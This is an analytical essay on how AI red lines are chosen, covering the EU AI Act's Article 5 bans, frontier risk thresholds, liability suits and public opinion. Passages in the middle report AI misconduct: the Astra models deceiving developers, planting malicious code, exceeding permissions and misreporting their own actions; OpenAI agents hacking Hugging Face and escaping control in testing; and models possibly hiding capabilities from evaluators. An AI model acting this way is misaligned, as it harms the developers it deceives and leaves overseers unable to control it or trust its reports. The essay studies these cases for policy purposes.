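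The fourth column comes from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before a European law's articles that explain its purpose. They first justify all eight bans on the ground that manipulative, exploitative and social-control practices contradict the values of dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, as well as Charter rights. They then give most bans a separate reason. The recital on crime prediction, probably the clearest, says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and never on a prediction based only on traits such as nationality, debt or number of children.

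Other reasons are less obviously about rights. One reason given in the recital on emotion recognition is that emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person, so the systems may be wrong. A more accurate product would answer that objection. The same recital also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and this objection would remain even if the software worked perfectly. A worker who has to look cheerful for eight hours a day has lost some privacy whether or not the camera reads the smile correctly.

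### Unacceptable risk and high risk

People often picture the AI Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission uses this picture, but *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act's articles do not always use these labels. The Act never defines "unacceptable risk".

The practical difference is that compliance work can make a high-risk system lawful, such as one that screens job applicants. No amount of documentation will legalise a system for reading the same applicants' emotions in the interview. Davvetas and colleagues express the rule for bans in logical notation:

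∀s (Banned(s) ↔ ∃p (Performs(s, p) ∧ ProhibitedPractice(p)))

Under the formula, an AI system *s* is banned if and only if it performs a practice *p* on the prohibited list. The formula has no term for the size of the harm or for any benefit. It also leaves out the judgement needed to apply any red line. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 means assessing each case individually.

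The Act bans some practices that may be less risky than ones it permits. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. By that measure, software that controls safety equipment in a power network could be far more dangerous than a webcam that monitors the mood of call-centre staff. Yet the Act permits the software, subject to requirements, and bans the mood monitoring.

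The rights-based view can explain this. A power network needs safety equipment, and the right response to a dangerous fault is better engineering. In the call centre, the employer's aim is itself wrong, so better engineering would only help the employer achieve it. However, the Act follows this logic only in part. Its bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so they still depend on severity and probability.

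### A principle or only a list

If the recitals contained a principle for choosing bans, readers could use it to predict roughly what is on the list. The obvious candidate, that the Act bans whatever violates fundamental rights, does not separate banned systems from high-risk ones. The Bundesnetzagentur describes the prohibited practices as ones that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values", but the Act also classes many systems as high-risk because of their effects on the same rights. A biased system for allocating welfare benefits can violate dignity and equality as badly as social scoring does, yet it is legal if the provider and the authority meet the requirements.

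Emotion recognition at borders is a hard case for anyone who believes that bans follow from a principle. In January 2021 EDRi mentioned AI that authorities had tested at European borders to detect lies in immigration applications, and said it had no credible scientific basis. The final Act cites the same scientific objection to emotion recognition, along with the imbalance of power, but bans it only in workplaces and education and classifies it as high-risk at the border. An asylum seeker is surely at least as dependent on a border guard as a worker is on a manager, and has more to lose from a false reading.

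Live facial recognition raises a similar problem. According to the recitals, it affects the private lives of many people and gives them little chance to correct a mistake before the police act. These are good reasons to treat it more strictly than a search through recorded footage, which the Act classes as high-risk. But the recitals also allow police to use live recognition where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks, and a violation of rights is supposed to rule out that kind of weighing. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study of Article 5, separates the article's absolute prohibitions from its relative ones and describes its restrictive scope as limited.

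Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU oversimplifies trust by treating AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. People may reasonably distrust a system even after an institution has declared its risks acceptable. Their argument is mainly about trust in permitted systems, but it also bears on the bans. If legislators decide what is acceptable, calling a risk "unacceptable" records their decision without providing a method for judging the next risk.

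In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) goes further and argues that every risk category contains a judgement about whose interests matter, and that such judgements tend to reproduce existing inequalities. The treatment of borders is a clear example of this. Fry also points out that nobody can calculate the probability of some AI harms, so a ranking by risk may look more scientific than it is.

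Defenders of the rights-based approach can reasonably reply that law rarely works by deduction from a single principle. Criminal codes ban both burglary and perjury without deriving them from one formula, yet few people regard the codes as arbitrary. The expert group relied on this kind of accumulated legal experience when it said in its draft that fundamental rights make rules clearer. A list also helps companies, because they can check a product against eight descriptions more easily than against the word "dignity". Davvetas and colleagues found that an AI system with access to the Act's text identified prohibited scenarios fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test was quite easy, though, because they had used another AI model to generate the scenarios from the text of Article 5.

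Defenders can also point out that in most of the banned practices, someone with power over other people tries to steer them without their knowledge or judges them by something other than their own conduct. This pattern explains the bans on social scoring, crime prediction and manipulation quite well. The expert group's draft similarly called for people to be treated as individuals and not merely as data subjects.

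Fundamental rights can justify each of the eight bans, but they did not determine which practices made the list. The recitals give a real reason for banning emotion recognition in the workplace. The ban does not protect migrants at the border because, in the negotiations of December 2023, national governments resisted new limits on policing and border control.

### How the list can grow

A list of bans that isn't based on a principle needs a way to handle practices nobody foresaw when it was written. The Commission's 2021 proposal provided for a yearly review of the high-risk list but not of the bans. In November 2021, 115 organisations asked for a robust and consistent way to update the Act's risk categories, according to the European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021). The final Act requires the Commission to assess both lists yearly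 and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The new use has to fall within an area that the Act already covers, such as education or policing, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. The Act's criteria for judging that risk include how many people a system could affect and whether they can realistically avoid it.

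The Commission cannot add a ban in this way. It has to propose an amendment to the Act, which the Parliament and the Council must both adopt. The two bans added in 2026, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, needed a new regulation. The process is slow, but it means an elected parliament votes on every new ban and the Commission cannot delete an old one on its own.

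The Act sets criteria for high-risk uses but has no comparable criteria for new bans. It instructs the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels and deciding what belongs on each list. This methodology could provide some of the principle missing from the recitals, particularly if it required the Commission to explain why a practice is allowed in one setting and banned in another.

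A practice that Article 5 doesn't list may still be illegal. The article leaves other prohibitions in EU law in place, including those in data protection and anti-discrimination law, and people can still challenge a government programme in court for violating their rights. The Dutch court stopped SyRI after such a challenge, four years before the AI Act existed.

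## The case for risk thresholds or liability instead of bans

Legislators who write a list of banned practices have to know in advance which practices deserve a ban. Supporters of risk thresholds doubt that the public can judge this for the most dangerous AI systems, and would leave the judgment to experts. Supporters of liability would make developers pay for harm after it happens, because they doubt that anyone can judge well enough in advance.

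### Dangers that are hard to see

According to Fry, EU meat safety rules measure risk by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella, which shoppers can't see. Some AI risks may be just as hard to spot. A model that can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus seems the same in daily use as one that can't, since both draft emails and correct homework. Telling them apart requires a test written by someone who knows which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at.

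Other dangerous industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. They add that a model's abilities can improve suddenly, and that an advanced model might conceal them during tests. On this view, it would be too late to act once a danger is obvious to everyone.

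Nuclear engineering shows how experts can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the method to a 1975 study, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. If a pump fails once in 1,000 years and its backup fails on one in 100 of those occasions, the plant loses both about once in 100,000 years. A regulator can then decide whether that is too often.

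The method requires engineers to list the ways a plant can fail, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system. Developers therefore mostly measure what a model can do and treat the result as a sign of how dangerous the model is.

### From a capability test to a halt

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, describe how a threshold should work. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. It then sets a measurable danger level for its models and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reaches the danger level, the safeguards have to meet the standard. If they can't, the company pauses development or release until they can.

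Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous once it can guide a novice through half the steps of growing a certain virus. The model's safeguards might then have to block 999 of every 1,000 attempts by hired testers to get such help. If more than one in 1,000 succeeded, the company would have to keep the model off the market.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows roughly this pattern. Its April 2025 version sets two levels, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the high level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases a high-level model. For a critical-level model, it also has to have safeguards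 during development, and must halt development if it doesn't. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable frameworks, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

A threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line because the law, or at least company policy, allows a dangerous model to be sold if its safeguards are good enough. This is also its advantage, since a biologist can keep using a powerful model for vaccine research while the company blocks requests it considers dangerous.

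Capability is an imperfect measure of risk, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who is likely to attack and how. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is more dangerous when criminal gangs are targeting hospitals, even if its test score stays the same. Many companies also look at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A company can report almost no marginal risk by comparing its model with a rival's equally dangerous one.

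Regulators have used an even rougher measure, the amount of computing used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A company can estimate this figure before training begins. But the figure is a weak indicator of what the model can do, and developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing.

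### What companies did after Seoul

Governments and companies that met in Seoul in May 2024 tried to make risk thresholds a shared commitment. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and twenty had signed by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They agreed to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the threshold.

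That last promise resembles a red line, but each company decides where to draw its own. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a safety framework by November 2025.

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

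The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents describe. SaferAI researchers also helped write the scheme that the criteria come from, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. But a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every point would still have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that the standard was not impossibly strict.

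The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers' risk frameworks some legal weight. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what these are. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" a pause, for example, would be hard to violate.

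These weaknesses undercut the claim that experts set the thresholds. The experts who write them mostly work for the company that would have to halt its product. Once someone can defend a particular number, a regulator could hire its own experts and set it, as nuclear regulators do.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One examined whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other examined how it reported its own actions.

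Both evaluations concern conduct, which Russell's proposed bans also target, rather than the kind of dangerous capability that most thresholds track. Astra might have passed under a framework that assessed only its capabilities.

OpenAI's standard also seems to have been partly relative. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had invented identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. It also attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI shelved only the newer version, though an ordinary person might well have rejected both.

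In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks governments, not private companies, should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors had a strong incentive to take advantage. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real commercial loss to respect its own red line, but it doesn't show that the company will do so again, and no outsider had the power to make OpenAI respect that line.

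### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two lines

A company's red line may also conflict with a government's demands, as Anthropic's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance did. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a clause, and the company refused. In March he declared its model, Claude, a "supply chain risk", and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

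Anthropic defended its two lines on different grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better technology could eventually remove the first objection, but it would make the second more serious by making surveillance more effective.

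In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the department. The decision depended on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology if somebody might sabotage or manipulate it. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear that the model would fail when the military needed it.

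Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A red line is supposed to end that kind of balancing. The democratic argument for the majority's view is that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's management. But the government is also a customer, and a customer that wants to use a weapon is not an impartial judge of whether it is too dangerous.

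The law is not settled. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different statute, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it.

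The ruling does not force Anthropic to supply Claude for autonomous weapons. The company can keep its red lines if it gives up the department as a customer, though it told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. The department can look for a supplier that sets fewer limits. OpenAI made the final decision on Astra because no public authority claimed that power, while the Pentagon made the final decision on its own use of AI. Congress could have settled either question by statute for every company and customer, but it had not done so.

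### Paying for harm instead

Opponents of special bans would not draw most of these red lines. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the law should deal with most harms after they occur. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a more demanding proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers strictly liable for some dangerous activities, so they would pay for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

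In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and told federal agencies to find rules that hold AI back and repeal or revise them. It also ordered a review of earlier consumer-protection investigations to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that unduly burden innovation. The administration therefore shared the objection to heavy regulation but did not fully accept liability as the alternative.

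One complaint about bans is that they prohibit good uses along with bad ones. For example, companies hire security testers to break into their own networks, and a flat ban on AI that hacks computers would deprive those testers of a useful tool. A court hearing a claim for damages can consider what happened and find the tester not liable. Legislators can often get a similar result by exempting hacking that the owner permits, much as the EU's nudification ban depends on consent. Such conditions make a ban longer and create more room for legal disputes.

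Bans may also become outdated, though bans on behaviour do so more slowly than rules tied to a technology. Liability has a clear advantage here, because courts have applied the duty to take reasonable care to railways, medicines and software without needing a new statute for each. Numerical thresholds are probably the most vulnerable to this problem, because they need repeated adjustment as models improve.

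A related argument is that new bans duplicate existing law. In 2025 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, advised businesses that the state's existing laws applied to their use of AI. Yet he fought a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, arguing that such a fast-moving technology calls for the flexibility that states can provide. The Senate rejected the proposal that July. Bonta evidently believed that existing law covered AI but that legislators might still need to add to it.

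The strength of the objection that bans hold back innovation depends heavily on the ban. Banning nudification apps would prevent very little research, but strictly enforcing Russell's four bans might remove every large language model from the market and end the medical and scientific work that people do with them. Anyone who proposes a ban that no developer can yet comply with has to take that loss seriously.

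Still, a shared rule can reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. When OpenAI held Astra back, it risked losing customers to companies that had made no such decision. A ban that applied to all of them would have reduced that risk, at least in countries that enforced the ban. For the same reason, a developer that already invests in safety may do better under a strict law than under voluntary rules.

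### California's suit against OpenAI

The main current test of liability began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It says this makes the company a "public nuisance", the legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

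California's suit supports the claim that existing law can reach new kinds of AI harm, since the state did not need a statute about runaway agents. Other states have tried similar routes. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on the public, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI unless a court counts a great many violations. Florida's Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

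California's suit seeks the profits OpenAI made from practices the state calls risky, and it also asks a judge to order the company to change them. Such an order would forbid certain conduct, as a ban does, but it would apply to one company and come after an incident, whereas a legislature can write a rule for the whole industry before one occurs. A supporter of liability who welcomes this suit therefore accepts that someone must sometimes tell developers what they may not do.

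Both sides will probably argue about what OpenAI could have foreseen. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because the law seldom blames people for accidents that nobody could have predicted. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped fund, that AI agents make this approach harder to apply. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, which may be something no human expected.

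Several companies may also contribute to the same harm. For example, a developer trains a model, a second company adapts it, and a bank uses it to deal with customers. The developer doesn't know the bank's plans, and the bank doesn't know the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that holding one company fully responsible would make it answer for things it didn't know about and couldn't control. Strict liability of the kind Weil proposes would avoid arguments about what each company could have foreseen, though the companies would still dispute who should pay.

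### Harm that nobody can repay

Liability discourages carelessness by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but no company can pay more than it owns. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed millions of people, the developer would go bankrupt after covering a tiny fraction of the damage. A developer that knows this has little financial reason to spend extra on preventing the worst outcomes, because it loses the same amount whether the damage is ten times its wealth or a thousand times.

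Weil's answer is for courts to add punitive damages when a system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The damages would reflect the possible catastrophe, so developers would pay for some of the worst risks while they could still be sued. The idea is ingenious, and the Hugging Face incident seems to fit it well. But it assumes that smaller incidents come before a disaster, and there would be none to penalize if a system escaped human control the first time something went seriously wrong.

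The case for liability also assumes that courts find out about the warnings. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even the attorney general of the state where OpenAI is based could not learn how often the company had come close to a serious accident.

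## Does public rejection pick out the right things to ban?

Stuart Russell would ban what ordinary people find unacceptable without needing an expert to explain why. Lawyers argued about a similar test long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1957 a British government committee recommended legalising sex between men in private because it believed the law should not enforce a particular pattern of private behaviour. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked that reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*.

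### Devlin and Hart on disgust

Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together much as a government does, so a society may use criminal law to protect its morality just as it uses treason law to protect its government. To find out what that morality is, he thought a legislator should imagine the kind of person who sits on a jury. Before the law banned a practice, Devlin wanted evidence that such a person would feel real "intolerance, indignation and disgust" rather than just dislike. He thought the law should otherwise tolerate as much freedom as it safely could.

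H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied to Devlin in an article the same year and later in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart saw no evidence that societies fall apart when some people privately depart from sexual convention. He argued that a society's morals can change without destroying it, and that Devlin could call such a change destruction only by equating the society with its morality at the time.

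Hart also doubted that strong feeling is good evidence of anything, because it may come from ignorance or superstition, as it did when people wanted witches burned. He thought a legislator should first ask whether the practice harms anyone. In 1967 Parliament legalised sex between men over 21 in private in England and Wales, and English society did not disintegrate afterwards.

### Kass and Nussbaum on repugnance

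Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, defended a version of Devlin's idea in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), written soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Kass wanted a ban on human cloning, but he conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. Still, he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom people can't fully put into words. Most people are certain that incest is wrong even between consenting adults, and few could give a complete argument for it. Kass therefore put the burden of argument on anyone who wants to dismiss such a widespread reaction.

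His position is attractive for new technology because legislators often have to act before anyone has measured the harm. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead child. Many people would recoil from it but might struggle to say whom it harms.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answered this line of thought in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) by separating disgust from indignation. Disgust is a fear of contamination that people can feel even when there is no danger. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people refused juice that a sterilised cockroach had touched. Majorities have also directed disgust at Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes. Indignation is a response to a wrong that someone has suffered, so an indignant person can give a reason that others can check. Nussbaum would let legislators rely on indignation but not on disgust alone.

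### What changes if the harm must be severe

The World Economic Forum group's test of obvious unacceptability requires severe harm as well as disgust. This meets Hart's main objection, since nobody could use the test to ban harmless private conduct. It also meets much of Nussbaum's. But it largely excludes Kass's view, because the chatbot that imitates a dead child would stay legal until somebody could show that it does serious harm.

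Hart's point about mistaken beliefs still applies. People judge how severe a harm is from what they have seen and heard, so they may overrate a vivid danger and overlook a hidden one. The harm requirement corrects only the first mistake, because a practice that does great damage but provokes no reaction still fails the test of public rejection and is left off the list.

Part of Nussbaum's worry also still applies. A majority that feels disgust at some people may feel little indignation on their behalf. The EU bans emotion recognition in offices but allows it at borders, and voters may find it easier to imagine themselves as the office worker than as the person at the border.

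### Support in polls, with and without a cost

Polls find large majorities for strict rules on AI, and a few have asked about behaviour close to Russell's examples. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 75% wanted the law to prohibit developing AI systems that can escape their environments, 63% wanted it to prohibit systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, and 60% wanted it to prohibit AI that is smarter than humans. It also found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

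The wording probably affects the answers, because "escape" implies that the system was rightly confined. A question about software that can copy itself to another server would describe much the same behaviour and might draw less opposition.

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of an absolute one, two groups that would disagree once a developer produced decent evidence of safety.

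In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Some 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

Support therefore holds up even if rules slow progress, but few people would notice slower progress. Accepting it doesn't mean agreeing to give up a chatbot they use every day at work, which strict enforcement of Russell's bans might require. Gallup also asked about rules in general, and people may be less willing to make sacrifices for a particular prohibition.

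In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In both groups, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions. Job losses worried 56% of the public to that degree, but only 25% of the experts. The experts may know more about what the technology can do, but they are also less likely to lose their jobs to it. Pew asked about worries, not bans, so the results don't show which group would choose better bans, though they suggest that the public would choose different ones.

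### Eleven months from Grok to the ban

The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images is a good test of what public rejection can achieve when a harm is easy to see. In late December 2025, Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot on X, gained a picture-editing feature. Users created and shared large numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Many of the pictures showed real people, including children, in bikinis without their consent (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*). AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images with the tool on 5 and 6 January alone (Briefly, *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*).

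Politicians reacted within days. By 8 January members of Renew Europe, a centrist group in the European Parliament, had written to the Commission's president, and one of them, Veronika Cifrová, wanted nudification tools "banned in Europe. Full stop" (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *Grok’s AI porn must stop*). A week later 57 members of the Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban the tools under the AI Act. The Commission had missed a deadline the previous August to review the Act's list of bans, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

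It wasn't obvious that the EU needed a new ban. The Commission called the behaviour illegal under existing rules, and the Parliament's lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft, as Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported. In late January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But that law governs how platforms handle illegal content, so, as Seck and Maier point out, it does little about a separate app that digitally undresses people and never publishes the results. In March the Commission confirmed that the AI Act did not even ban apps that generate child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

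Among the national governments, Spain proposed the ban. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper that collects governments' comments, records support from Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia, each with reservations. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding any prohibitions because they might delay the rest of the bill. France joined Spain in pressing for the ban, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that the two "won their case".

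Finland wanted to protect the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The proposal contained no new bans. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so legislators had to finish before then. Supporters of the ban added it to this bill when it was already moving quickly.

The Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, press release). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. One of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari, said there was no list of targeted apps, "but we all know what Grok and X did" (Eunews, 2026). The other, Michael McNamara, told AFP that the EU had "drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026).

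The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. Members were voting on the whole package, so the abstentions are weak evidence of members' views on the ban. The regulation is dated 8 July, just over six months after the scandal broke, whereas the original AI Act took three years. The ban took effect on 2 December.

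In the recitals that explain the ban, the legislators call intimate images made without consent a form of sexual violence, mainly against women, that threatens victims' dignity, autonomy and private life and may cause lasting psychological harm. They add that AI enables this abuse "at scale". For child sexual abuse material, they also warn that synthetic images could make violence against children seem normal. They mention neither Grok nor the public outcry. Public anger got the ban onto the agenda, but the legislators justified it by the harm to victims, roughly as Hart would have wanted.

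### What Article 5 now forbids

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers intimate images of people who have not consented, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

| | Point (ba) | Point (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden material | Realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexual activity | Material and performances that a 2011 EU directive defines as child sexual abuse, including synthetic material |
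| Effect of consent | Lawful if consent is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit | None |
| Main exclusions | Cartoonish bodies, images that leave intimate parts covered, edits that reveal nothing more, and some medical uses | Cases where national law provides a defence, such as police investigations and safety testing |

In point (ba), "realistic" refers to the person, not the scene, so a believable nude of a politician on the moon is covered. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts.

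That definition leaves out much of what caused the scandal. Seck and Maier warned in March that many of Grok's pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily fall under the ban. The final text does exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. This exclusion may also cover AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which circulated shortly before the June vote. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reports another example from the researcher Silvia Semenzin. An AI image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab may feel to her like a serious violation, although most Europeans would see nothing sexual in it.

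The legislators had a reason to draw the line at nudity, since a ban on every humiliating picture would also cover satire and a great deal of ordinary photo editing. But as a result, the law bans a somewhat different set of images from the one the public rejected.

### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Most image generators are not built to undress people, although many could. Their providers need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden material without significant technical modification.

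If a photo editor returns a nude whenever a user types "remove her dress", the outcome is foreseeable and repeatable, so the provider needs safeguards. A user who downloads an open model and retrains it on pornography has probably made a significant technical modification, and the original provider is not responsible for the result.

European Union legislators list measures that could count as reasonable, including removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on users' reports. Which measures are reasonable depends on the system. A company that runs its model on its own website can watch for abuse and block offenders, which the publisher of a freely downloadable model can't do. A tool intended for intimate images of real people, such as a medical simulator, needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

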